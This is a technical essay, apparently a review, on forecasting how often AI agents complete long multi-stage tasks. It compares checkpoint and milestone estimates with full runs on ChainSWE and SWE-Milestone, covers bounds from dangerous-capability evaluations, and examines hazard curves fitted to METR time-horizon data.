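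The shortened version also removes information, so it does not isolate the effect of context length. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept its running total correct for longer when its context included fewer previous turns. That task requires only the latest total, so everything older was useless and some of it was wrong. The two results are compatible if shortening the history helps when the removed text is a distraction and hurts when the task requires it.

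*ProgramDistill* (2026) gives some support to Mittal's conclusion on more realistic tasks, in which agents repair web applications. Deeper tasks require more repairs that depend on each other. Most of the growth in prompt size occurred by a depth of four repairs, but success kept falling at greater depths. Success also fell with depth among runs with similar average prompt sizes. Within a single task, longer prompts were weakly correlated with higher success (0.11). These are comparisons between existing runs, not an experiment, and average prompt size doesn't show how much text the agent had when it failed.

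Extra text can cause errors even when the number of steps stays the same. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. From the 16,000 steps without a counting error, a tester would have forecast that at least 93% of 400-step runs would keep the count right. The same text had little or no measurable effect on copying the code and adding the numbers. Extra context therefore affects some parts of a task more than others, which a single error rate for the whole agent would hide.

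Dividing the same work into turns differently also changes the result. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst when both the number of turns and the work per turn were moderately high. A tester who extrapolates by the number of steps a task requires should therefore keep the number of steps per turn constant.

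### Adding new kinds of work

Rates measured on a short task can only cover the operations it contains. Sinha and colleagues tested models separately on looking up numbers and on adding pairs of numbers, and the models were almost perfect at both over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and they did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. Multiplying the accuracies for lookup and addition would have given too optimistic a forecast, because neither test required the models to keep a total.

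*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduces HORIZON, a benchmark with more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. One of them, *depth extension*, inserts steps that even an ideal agent cannot skip, such as permission checks in an operating system. If the original task had no permission checks, the agent's error rate on it cannot be used to forecast how the agent will handle them.

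*Breadth extension* joins independent tasks into one, which suits a forecast much better because a tester can measure the success rate on each task separately and multiply the rates. The joined task may still require extra work. For example, a robot that has stacked cubes may have to check that it has not knocked them over while doing the next job. HORIZON counts these actions as part of the longer task, so the tester should also measure the agent's success at them before attributing a shortfall from the forecast to the length of the run.

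The causes of failure in HORIZON also changed with length. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a condition in the instructions, came to dominate as tasks got longer. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 40 runs. If planning and memory failures are rare on short tasks, the measured *q* mostly reflects other kinds of error. Their share of failures could have grown because their rate rose or because other failures became less common. To tell which happened, a tester would have to count each kind of error per step at every length.

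## Testing forecasts on software and research tasks made of stages

Testers can often divide a real software project into stages that each have their own tests, though they cannot lengthen it by repeating one operation. They can then forecast success on the whole project without step labels by measuring how often the agent passes each stage from a prepared starting point, called a *checkpoint*, and multiplying those rates. To check the forecast, they compare it with the share of full runs that pass every stage.

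### What a checkpoint contains

Suppose the owner of the web shop wants to sell in several currencies. In stage 1 the agent adds a currency to the order records, and in stage 2 it adds the currency to the order export. Whether or not the stages are independent, the chance of passing both equals the chance of passing stage 1 times the chance of passing stage 2 among runs that passed stage 1. The forecast can therefore go wrong only if the agent's success rate on stage 2 from the checkpoint differs from its rate in full runs that reach stage 2.

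A clean checkpoint contains the files as a correct reference solution left them. It leaves out any damage that the agent's own earlier work would have done, so the forecast tends to be too high. Files from the agent's successful runs include that damage, but the tester has to collect those runs first, and there may be very few if an early stage is hard.

Starting a fresh conversation removes old mistakes and clutter, but also anything useful the agent had learned about the code. If the instructions mention the export, part of the agent's work is already done. Peng and colleagues suggest that checkpoints with a realistic history may be more relevant for predicting performance in actual use.

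A correct but unusual solution may not fit the next checkpoint. For example, the reference solution might store the currency in each order, while the agent puts it in a separate table. Both pass the stage 1 tests, but the stage 2 checkpoint uses the reference layout, so the success rate measured from it is a poor guide to how often the agent can build on its own layout. The stage 2 tests may even depend on the reference layout and fail a correct export. A tester can prepare a checkpoint for each kind of solution, or simulate the branches, but both take more work than multiplying a few rates.

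### Chains of bugs in one repository

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much inherited files matter when agents fix real bugs. It arranged 304 issues from 54 Python projects into 100 chains of bugs whose fixes change overlapping code. Of these chains, 97 were three bugs long. Seven language models attempted the chains, each with three ways of managing its context.

Each agent worked in three modes. In the first, the repository already contained correct fixes for all earlier bugs. In the second, it contained the agent's own earlier edits, right or wrong, and each bug began with a fresh conversation. In the third, both the agent's edits and the conversation carried over from one bug to the next. In every mode, the agent had up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug.

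Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct repository, but only 36.5% when they started from their own earlier edits. Keeping the conversation as well made almost no difference on average (36.9%), though it raised GPT-5.5's rate from 42.2% to 46.8%.

The table gives the average rates for the seven models on the three-bug chains.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
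|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repository | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| Agent's own edits | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |
| Own edits and conversation | 55.4% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

When the agent started from a correct repository, the later bugs were slightly easier than the first, so increasing difficulty cannot explain the decline in the other two rows.

A forecast for a chain predicts whether the agent will fix every bug in it, and by that measure the forecast error is smaller than this suggests. Jin and colleagues report that agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they attempted each bug from a correct repository. Because those attempts were separate, this share estimates what a tester would get by multiplying the stage rates within each chain and averaging over the chains. When the agents worked on their own edits, they completed 17.0% of chains. The horizon residual, which compares the forecast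 with the observed rate, is only 0.16.

The chain rate fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context method, rose in two and stayed the same in two. All 21 used the same chains, so this is weaker evidence of a real drop than 21 separate experiments would be.

The success rate fell by more than a third per bug but only about 15% per chain, because most of the additional failures came after a chain had already failed. Allowing for the three longer chains, the published rates imply that agents fixed the third bug in at least 41% of runs that had fixed the first two, and in at most 12% of runs that had missed one. The state of the repository is a likelier explanation for this difference than a mix of easy and hard chains, because agents starting from a correct repository fixed all the bugs in a chain no more often than the separate rates would predict.

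Which rates to use therefore depends on what the tester wants to forecast. Rates from a correct repository came close to predicting how many chains the agents would complete. They would badly overestimate how many bugs the agents would fix in total, since that number includes bugs attempted after an earlier failure. Multiplying the three rates in the middle row of the table underestimates chain completion. The result is 4%, about a quarter of the true chain rate, because those rates include attempts on chains that had already failed.

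Three bugs is also a short chain. If each bug after the first added the same amount to the residual, a chain of 20 bugs would have a residual of about 1.5, and the forecast would be nearly five times too high. Jin and colleagues could not build chains longer than five bugs from the available data, so nobody can yet check this with ChainSWE.

They also tried to count the failures that the agents' earlier edits had caused. They took 663 failures on second and third bugs, all from agents that kept their full transcript while working on a bug, and checked whether the same agent had fixed the same bug when it started from a correct repository. The agent had done so in 318 cases (48%).

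This share is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug in either mode and tries once in each. When it fails on its own edits, it will still succeed from the correct repository 60% of the time by chance. The fall in success rates is better evidence that the inherited files made the agent less likely to succeed. The success rates by position imply about 900 later failures for these agents, so the 663 seem to be a subset, perhaps excluding bugs the agent never properly attempted.

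The way Jin and colleagues chose the chains probably enlarges the gap between the modes. They kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half the bugs when starting from a correct repository. This prevents impossible bugs from dominating the results, but it also favors bugs that are easy to fix from that starting point.

Some later tests also depend on details missing from the earlier issue descriptions. In one chain, the reference fix changed five files, while the agent changed only the two named in the issue. A later test failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. In cases like this, part of the residual comes from how the stages fit together, and a more reliable agent would not necessarily remove it.

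The size of the drop also depended on the agent's setup. The rate per bug fell by an average of 33% for agents that kept their full transcript, and by 40% or 41% for those that summarized it or passed file edits to a helper model. Testers should not apply a residual measured with one setup to another setup.

### Why separate and continuous scores are not yet a forecast

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. Its benchmark reconstructs part of the history of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a group of related code changes with its own tests. There are 109 dependencies between milestones, and an agent receives a milestone only after finishing everything it depends on.

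Agents scored above 80% when they attempted milestones separately, starting each one from the correct code. The best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6, when they worked through a project continuously, building on their own code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work.

The 80% and 38% are scores that give partial credit, not probabilities of success, so they can't be treated as a forecast and its result. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of required tests that the agent makes pass and the share of changed test results that are improvements. The average milestone requires the agent to make about 17 failing tests pass. An agent that fixed 12 of 17 on every milestone and broke nothing would score 83% without completing any. In continuous work, no agent fully completed more than 13.37% of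 milestones.

The 38% is also an average over milestones, while the product of stage rates forecasts the chance of completing all of them. Projects in the benchmark have 14 milestones on average. If an agent completed each with probability 0.8 when starting from correct code, the product would be 4%. Comparing that with 38% would misleadingly make the forecast look far too pessimistic.

The average score can count one mistake several times, as Mittal's average accuracy per step can. If the agent breaks an old test early and never fixes it, that failure can lower the score at every later milestone.

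A tester would first measure how often the agent fully completes each milestone when it starts from the correct code. Multiplying the rates for a milestone and everything it depends on would give a forecast of how often the agent completes the whole set. The tester would then compare that forecast with the share of full runs that complete the same set, which requires repeated full runs. Deng and colleagues put the cost of one pass through all seven projects at about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, so a hundred passes would cost about $50,000.

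### The milestone method and its test

Evaluators had already used checkpoints for a different purpose, to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) estimated how likely agents were to complete multi-step tasks that could make them dangerous. They divided each task into ordered milestones, started the agent at each one from a human-written solution, and combined the success rates.

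Suppose a task has three milestones, each with a 10% success rate. The agent completes the whole task about once in 1,000 runs, so 100 full runs will probably contain no successes. Running each milestone 100 times will produce about 30 successes in total, which is usually enough to estimate the product of the three rates to within a factor of two. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone estimate is at least as precise as an estimate from full runs if each milestone is run as many times as the full task would be. The proof assumes that the agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in order.

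The researchers then tested the method on ten tasks that involved running code, using a terminal, and solving logic and math problems. Each task had two to eight milestones. The agents used GPT-4o or, on easier tasks, GPT-3.5. For every task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone. Each run at a later milestone continued a randomly chosen successful run from the previous milestone, with the same transcript and number of messages left, instead of starting from a clean reference solution.

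The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone and at the end. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series of puzzles in folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Physical calculation | 56% | 58% | 91% |
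| Analysis of a sales file | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% |

Under strict grading, the milestone runs started from states that the agent had reached itself, and success meant passing every milestone. The product of the milestone success rates therefore had to equal the full-run rate, apart from sampling error. The close match shows that the procedure works when its conditions hold, but not how often they hold.

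Under outcome grading, all ten estimates were too low, and on seven tasks the full-run success rate was above the estimate's 97.5% interval. On two of those seven, it was less than two percentage points above the upper limit. The uncertainty from a hundred full runs is larger than that, so about five of the seven misses are clear.

Agents can reach a correct final answer without passing every milestone. They may do the work in a different order, skip a part, or repair a wrong intermediate answer later. On the physical calculation, about a third of the full runs ended with the right answer but failed the strict criterion. This may also have happened in the twenty-stage chains of software calls described earlier, which agents completed far more often than multiplying the stage rates would predict.

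Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favor the milestone method. They expect larger underestimates on open-ended work such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent could reasonably start with any of several bugs. That seems likely, although their test covers only short tasks and two models that are now old.

### Misses in opposite directions

ChainSWE and the milestone test miss in different directions because they differ in both the starting point and the definition of success:

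| Comparison | Start of a later stage | Full run succeeds if | Forecast | Observed | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Correct reference fixes | Every bug passes its tests | 20.0% | 17.0% | 0.16 |
| Højmark and colleagues, strict | Agent's own successful run | Every milestone is right | 44% | 46% | −0.04 |
| Højmark and colleagues, outcome | Agent's own successful run | Final answer is right | 44% | 58% | −0.27 |

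Testing each stage from a clean start biases a forecast upward, because in a full run the agent has to work with whatever it produced earlier. Assuming that the agent must complete every stage biases the forecast downward if a full run can succeed some other way.

Both errors can occur in the same forecast and cancel. The agent that passes each of four repairs 80% of the time from a clean checkpoint has a forecast success rate of 41%. Suppose that in full runs its own earlier edits reduce the rate to 70% per repair, so only 24% of runs pass all four checks. If the agent still produces working software in 22% of the other runs, its overall success rate is 41%. The residual is about zero, even though the forecast overestimates the pass rate per repair and omits runs that succeed despite a failed check. The two errors probably wouldn't cancel on a longer task.

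A tester can separate the two errors by grading the same full runs for both strict success and outcome success. In the milestone test, the residual of −0.27 is the sum of −0.04 (forecast minus strict success) and −0.23 (strict success minus outcome success). Most of the error therefore came from runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone. Grading ChainSWE's finished repositories against the tests for all the bugs at once would likewise show how much of the error comes from agents that fix an earlier bug late.

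### What zero successes at every stage certify

If the agent fails every run at every milestone, the product of the measured success rates is zero. Success may still be possible, so a tester needs an upper limit on its probability instead. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what can be concluded from such results. One of their examples comes from Phuong and colleagues' evaluation, in which two models each failed all ten runs at all four milestones of a task.

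If the true success rates are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the probability of 40 failures is

(1 − *p*₁)¹⁰ (1 − *p*₂)¹⁰ (1 − *p*₃)¹⁰ (1 − *p*₄)¹⁰.

With 97.5% confidence, the tester can rule out any set of rates that makes this probability less than 1 in 40. Among the remaining rates, the product is largest when all four are equal, at about 8.8%, so the chance of completing the task in one uninterrupted pass is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed full runs would only lower the limit to 8.8%. The limit from the milestone record is so much lower because the tester assumes that the agent has to get past four separate obstacles.

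A deployed agent may get many attempts, however, and the limit then depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The agent needs four successes in a row if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only four in total if it keeps the milestones it has passed. With a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is below 0.6% if it has to start over and about 98% if it keeps its progress.

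What a tester can conclude from the same 40 failures therefore depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. Suppose the tester wants to certify that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If failures erase all progress, the tester can certify this for up to 169 attempts with a simple formula, or up to 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the tester can certify it for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves its files after each stage is closer to the second case, so a tester who assumed full resets could greatly understate the risk.

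Testers can certify more attempts by observing more failures, but the number of failures they need also depends on whether each one erases the agent's progress. For a four-milestone task, a million attempts and a target risk of 1 in 10,000, the same confidence level requires about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

These limits hold only if the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal. In the milestone test, agents often reached correct answers without doing so. The limits also require that the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and note that the test runs do not check it. ChainSWE gives some reason to think that clean starts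 usually overstate success, which would make the limit cautious. But ChainSWE's result is an average over bug fixes, and an agent might do better in deployment if it learns from its earlier attempts.

The outcomes of different attempts may also share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 5% of deployments some detail of the setup makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails. A tester who uses a new deployment for each test run will measure a 5% success rate at each milestone, and multiplying the rates for two milestones gives a 0.25% chance of completing both. The true chance is 5%, because a deployment that passes the first milestone always passes the second.

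Doubling the record to 20 failures at each of the four milestones would lower the limit for a single pass to about 1 in 240,000 but would not test any of these assumptions.

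## Comparing forecasts with measured time horizons

METR's public time-horizon data contain tens of thousands of agent runs on tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. The data record how long each task takes a person but not how many steps it requires. Comparing a forecast in required steps with a measured horizon therefore means converting steps to human task time, and this conversion can change the shape of the forecast.

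### From required steps to human minutes

METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, then

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls, because each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success by 2ᵝ. Statisticians call this curve *log-logistic*. METR (2026) chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. It calculates the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve, as *h* / 4^(1/*β*), and does not measure it separately.

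The three-state chain forecasts success as *g*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of required steps. METR measures task length by how long the task takes a human, so to compare the two, a tester needs the number of required steps per minute of human work. With the worked example's *g* of about 0.995, the 50% horizon is 135 minutes at one required step per minute and 67 minutes at two.

We can't use the number of actions people take on a task as the number an agent will take. METR finds that agents take fewer actions than people on the tasks the agents complete, because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

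The number of required steps per minute may also change with task length. Suppose a 10-minute task has 10 required steps, and the number of steps grows as the 0.6th power of human time. A 1,000-minute task then has 158 required steps, instead of the 1,000 it would have at a fixed rate of one per minute, and the chain forecasts 44% success for the first agent instead of 0.6%. The agent's hazard per human minute falls as tasks get longer, even though its hazard per required step stays the same.

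Some evidence suggests that the relation between human time and difficulty changes with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily at other lengths. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tester who fitted a half-life to tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would see little decline in success and greatly overestimate the success rate at 5 hours.

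Nguyen and Fithian measured how difficult tasks were but not how many steps they required, so the plateau could mean either that longer tasks in this range need few extra steps or that their steps are easier. Their curves predicted results on withheld task families better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two curves were nearly the same.

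### Testing the half-life

Under a constant hazard, the ratio between any two horizons is fixed. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has a 51% chance of completing all three. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord tested the first ratio in the half-life essay using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which is close for data this noisy.

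The half-life model fit Claude Opus 4.5 less well. Claude's 50% horizon on METR's older suite was 289 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. A LessWrong discussion, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, noted that the 80% horizon had stayed between 27 and 32 minutes since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while the 50% horizon climbed.

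The mismatch looks worse when extrapolating from short tasks to long ones, as a forecaster would. A constant hazard that gives 80% success on 27-minute tasks gives only 9% on 289-minute tasks, where METR's curve gives 50%. The forecast is therefore far too pessimistic, with a horizon residual of −1.7 at an extrapolation ratio of 10.7.

However, the size of the forecast error depends heavily on how the curve was fitted. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data for the older suite with somewhat different rules and put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 132 minutes. The refit removes most of the discrepancy, since its slope implies an 80% horizon of 33 minutes and a half-life model predicts 43.

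At the time, a penalty term in METR's own fit made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered their 80% horizons. METR removed the term in March 2026, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. That is too little to explain the whole difference between 289 and 132 minutes.

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. METR tried counting every run of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The curve has only two parameters, so a few failures on easy tasks make it shallower everywhere. A tester checking a forecast should compare it with success rates on groups of tasks of similar length, as well as with the horizons.

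### Hazards that seem to fall

Ord took the half-life model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. Poor recovery does not follow from the fit, because a chain with frequent recovery also has a nearly constant hazard after its first few steps.

The half-life model did not fit human performance well. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve might average over people of different ability.

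In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

success = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵃ).

The scale *λ* sets the length of task an agent can manage, and the shape *a* sets how the hazard changes with task length. The hazard is constant when *a* is 1, falls when *a* is below 1, and rises when *a* is above 1. The shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Each doubling of task length lowers the hazard per minute by 24% at a shape of 0.6 and by 35% at 0.37.

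Every model's shape parameter was below 1, meaning that its hazard fell during a task. Hamilton concluded that agents do not accumulate errors, and that people are better than agents at lowering their hazard during a task. Larger models had better scale parameters but showed no clear improvement in shape. Hamilton also warned that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data, so it is hard to say what the falling hazard describes.

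Ord changed his mind in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as a half-life curve, because it includes the half-life as a special case, but Ord was persuaded by the Weibull shape parameter, which was significantly below 1 for every model. He now expected agents to do better than a half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

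Opus 4.5's high 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon suggested a shape parameter close to the human one, but Hamilton's fit gave it one similar to other agents'. METR's estimates of 289 minutes for the 50% horizon and 27 minutes for the 80% horizon imply a shape parameter of 0.48, while Zhao's refitted curve implies about 0.81. The discrepancy may therefore come more from how METR's curve was fitted than from anything unusual about Opus 4.5.

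The choice of curve matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's 50% horizon. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours. The log-logistic curve has a slope of 1, close to the slopes Zhao finds for leading models on the older suite.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 16 hours | Success at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.5 minutes | 77 minutes | 6% | 0.1% |
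| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 12 seconds | 36 minutes | 20% | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 0.2 seconds | 11 minutes | 31% | 20% |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 2.4 minutes | 60 minutes | 20% | 9% |

If a half-life curve and a log-logistic curve give the same success rate at 4 hours, their rates at 40 hours differ by a factor of about 90. For short tasks, the log-logistic curve's 99% horizon is 12 times that of the Weibull curve with shape 0.6. Ord gives a 20-fold gap for the curves fitted to METR's data. Hamilton gives 10-fold and 100-fold gaps but lists both at a 99.9% success rate, so one of the rates must be a misprint.

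The data do not show which curve is right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of the models in Hamilton's analysis and the log-logistic for another seven, and a joint analysis slightly favored the log-logistic. METR found something similar when it predicted agents' success on task families left out of the fit. A log-logistic curve with one slope for all agents predicted best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as most of the others.

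Collecting more easy tasks would help only slowly. Hamilton estimates that a tester would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart by failures as rare as one in 10,000. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards the 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. The 0.2-second figure in the table is a good reason to agree with him, since nobody could set a task that short.

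### The same curve from constant hazards

The dispute so far assumed that a falling hazard in the curve means a falling hazard within a task. Zhao shows that this does not follow. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard *u* per human minute, so a task of length *t* has a success probability of e⁻ᵘᵗ. Suppose also that *u* varies between tasks with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/*h*. Averaging over all the possible hazards, from zero to infinity, gives

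∫ *h* e⁻ʰᵘ e⁻ᵘᵗ d*u* = *h*/(*h* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/*h*).

This is exactly METR's curve with a slope of 1. The curve's hazard falls as tasks get longer, even though no single task has a falling hazard, because the long tasks that agents still complete are mostly those with a low hazard per minute.

The same is true of every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, and of every Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. All of Hamilton's shapes are in that range. Zhao also simulated data with a constant hazard in each task and got a fitted Weibull shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

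The hazard within each task could even be rising. Zhao models it as a Weibull hazard with shape *k* and finds that a log-logistic curve with slope *β* can arise from any *k* ≥ *β*. A time-horizon curve therefore gives a lower limit on *k* but no upper limit, and more runs or better curve fitting would not provide one.

METR's tasks of the same length vary a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if all tasks that take humans the same time were equally hard for an agent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%.

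### What two runs of the same task add

Agreement between runs also offers a way to estimate *k*. Let each task have a success probability of

exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)ᵏ),

where *Z* is the task's own difficulty and *s* is a time scale common to all tasks. If two runs of a task are independent, they both succeed with the square of this probability, which doubles the exponent. Multiplying *t* by 2 to the power 1/*k* would double it too. Averaged over tasks, the chance that two runs both succeed at length *t* therefore equals the chance that one run succeeds at the longer length.

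If the hazard is constant, *k* is 1 and the multiplier is 2, so two runs should both complete a one-hour task as often as one run completes a two-hour task. The equivalent task for a single run is 3.2 hours long if *k* is 0.6 and 1.4 hours long if *k* is 2. The two-success curve is the single-run curve shifted by 1/*k* on an axis where each unit is a doubling of human time. A shift below one suggests that the hazard rises during the task, and a shift above one suggests that it falls.

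This test also works without the Weibull form. Requiring two successes exactly doubles the exponent. If the average hazard per minute never increases with task length, doubling the length at most doubles the exponent, so the shift must be at least one at every length.

Zhao applied the method to METR's older suite (TH1.0, with 170 tasks) and its enlarged one (TH1.1, with 228). The suites share 155 tasks, so the second test is not an independent replication of the first. Frontier models here are those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

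Runs that start together can fail together because of a shared problem, such as a broken server. They then agree more often than independent runs would, which makes the estimated shift too small. Zhao therefore repeated the estimate using only pairs of runs from different batches, where a new batch begins after a gap of more than an hour between start times. The table counts the frontier models whose whole 95% interval for 1/*k* was below one.

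| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs, all tasks | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, tasks timed by people only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, tasks with estimated times only | Not available | 0 of 6 |

For Opus 4.5 on the older suite, the shift from different batches was 0.43, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.79. Two runs both succeeded at a given length about as often as one run succeeded on tasks 1.35 times as long. Under a constant hazard, those tasks would be twice as long. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, compared with 4 times shorter under a constant hazard.

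No model's interval was entirely above one in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs don't support Hamilton's claim that agents' hazard falls during a task. But the intervals are often wide, so these results aren't evidence that the hazard doesn't fall.

The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker on TH1.1. About 70% of its tasks have measured human working times, and experts estimated the times for the rest. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed, none of the ten intervals was entirely below one. The smaller sample would widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models, the median shift was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated times. Because the median for all tasks is lower than the other two, mixing the two kinds of task may produce part of the apparent rise. This is only a suspicion, because the three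 medians cover slightly different sets of models.

The slopes also depend on the suite. o3 and GPT-5 have slopes of 1.07 and 1.11 on TH1.0, but 0.90 and 0.79 on TH1.1. A mixture of constant hazards cannot produce a slope above 1, so it could produce only the TH1.1 slopes. Zhao gives no intervals for these slopes.

All the estimates require the curve to be log-logistic and the mix of easy and hard tasks to be the same at every length. The plateau that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes casts doubt on the first condition, though less for frontier models than for weaker ones. The estimates also require any relationship between a task's difficulty and its number of runs to be the same at every length. Runs in different batches must be independent too, and METR's data allow only a weak check of this. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of models tested.

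Errors in the human times probably work against Zhao's finding. If the recorded times scatter at random around the true ones, the scatter spreads the two curves further apart and makes 1/*k* look too large. Correcting for errors of the size METR estimates would lower the median shift for frontier models on TH1.1 from 0.52 to 0.43. That correction would be wrong if the recorded time were instead a typical value for a group of tasks, with the true times scattered around it.

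### Is a long task a short one continued?

Even a correct estimate of *k* describes progress through a task only if what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption* is true. Under this assumption, a task that takes a person four hours starts like a one-hour task and then continues in the same way for three more hours. METR's data cannot be used to test this because they include no task at two lengths.

The assumption is doubtful for METR's suite. Its shortest tasks come from a separate set, and many involve something like looking up a fact, while the longest include research engineering. The first hour of debugging a complex system may be mostly reading, with the difficult decisions coming later, so it may not carry the same risk as a complete one-hour task.

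The plateau in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard. If a 30-minute task were a 2-minute task continued at the same hazard, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time at 2 minutes would succeed only 21% of the time at 30, but difficulty hardly changed. A mixture of constant hazards doesn't explain this either, because its hazard can fall with task length but cannot rise again, as the observed hazard does beyond 30 minutes. More likely, the 30-minute tasks in the suite are a different kind of work that is about as hard for AI models as the 2-minute ones.

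Without the prefix assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that the chance of failure on a task grows more than proportionally with the time it takes a human. This could happen because errors build up during a run or because longer tasks contain harder decisions. The synthetic experiments described earlier varied the length of the same task, and most found that errors became more frequent on longer versions. That matches the direction of Zhao's result on TH1.0, but the experiments used tasks such as letter shifting and running totals, which are very different from debugging.

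A direct test would stop a four-hour task at several points, with a success check at each, and run every shortened version many times. Zhao proposes using such *nested prefixes* and deliberately inserting errors to separate the effects of differences between tasks from those of self-conditioning and recovery.

### The long end of METR's suite

Forecasters care most about the longest tasks, for which METR has the least data. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts 6% success at 16 hours, while the log-logistic curve and the Weibull curve with shape 0.6 both predict 20%. If all 31 tasks took 16 hours, they would usually be enough to reject the half-life model, but no number of 16-hour tasks could distinguish the other two. At 40 hours, the log-logistic curve predicts 9% and the Weibull curve 6%, and telling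 them apart would take roughly 700 independent tasks. Running the same few tasks more often is a poor substitute, since repeated runs of a task mostly give the same result.

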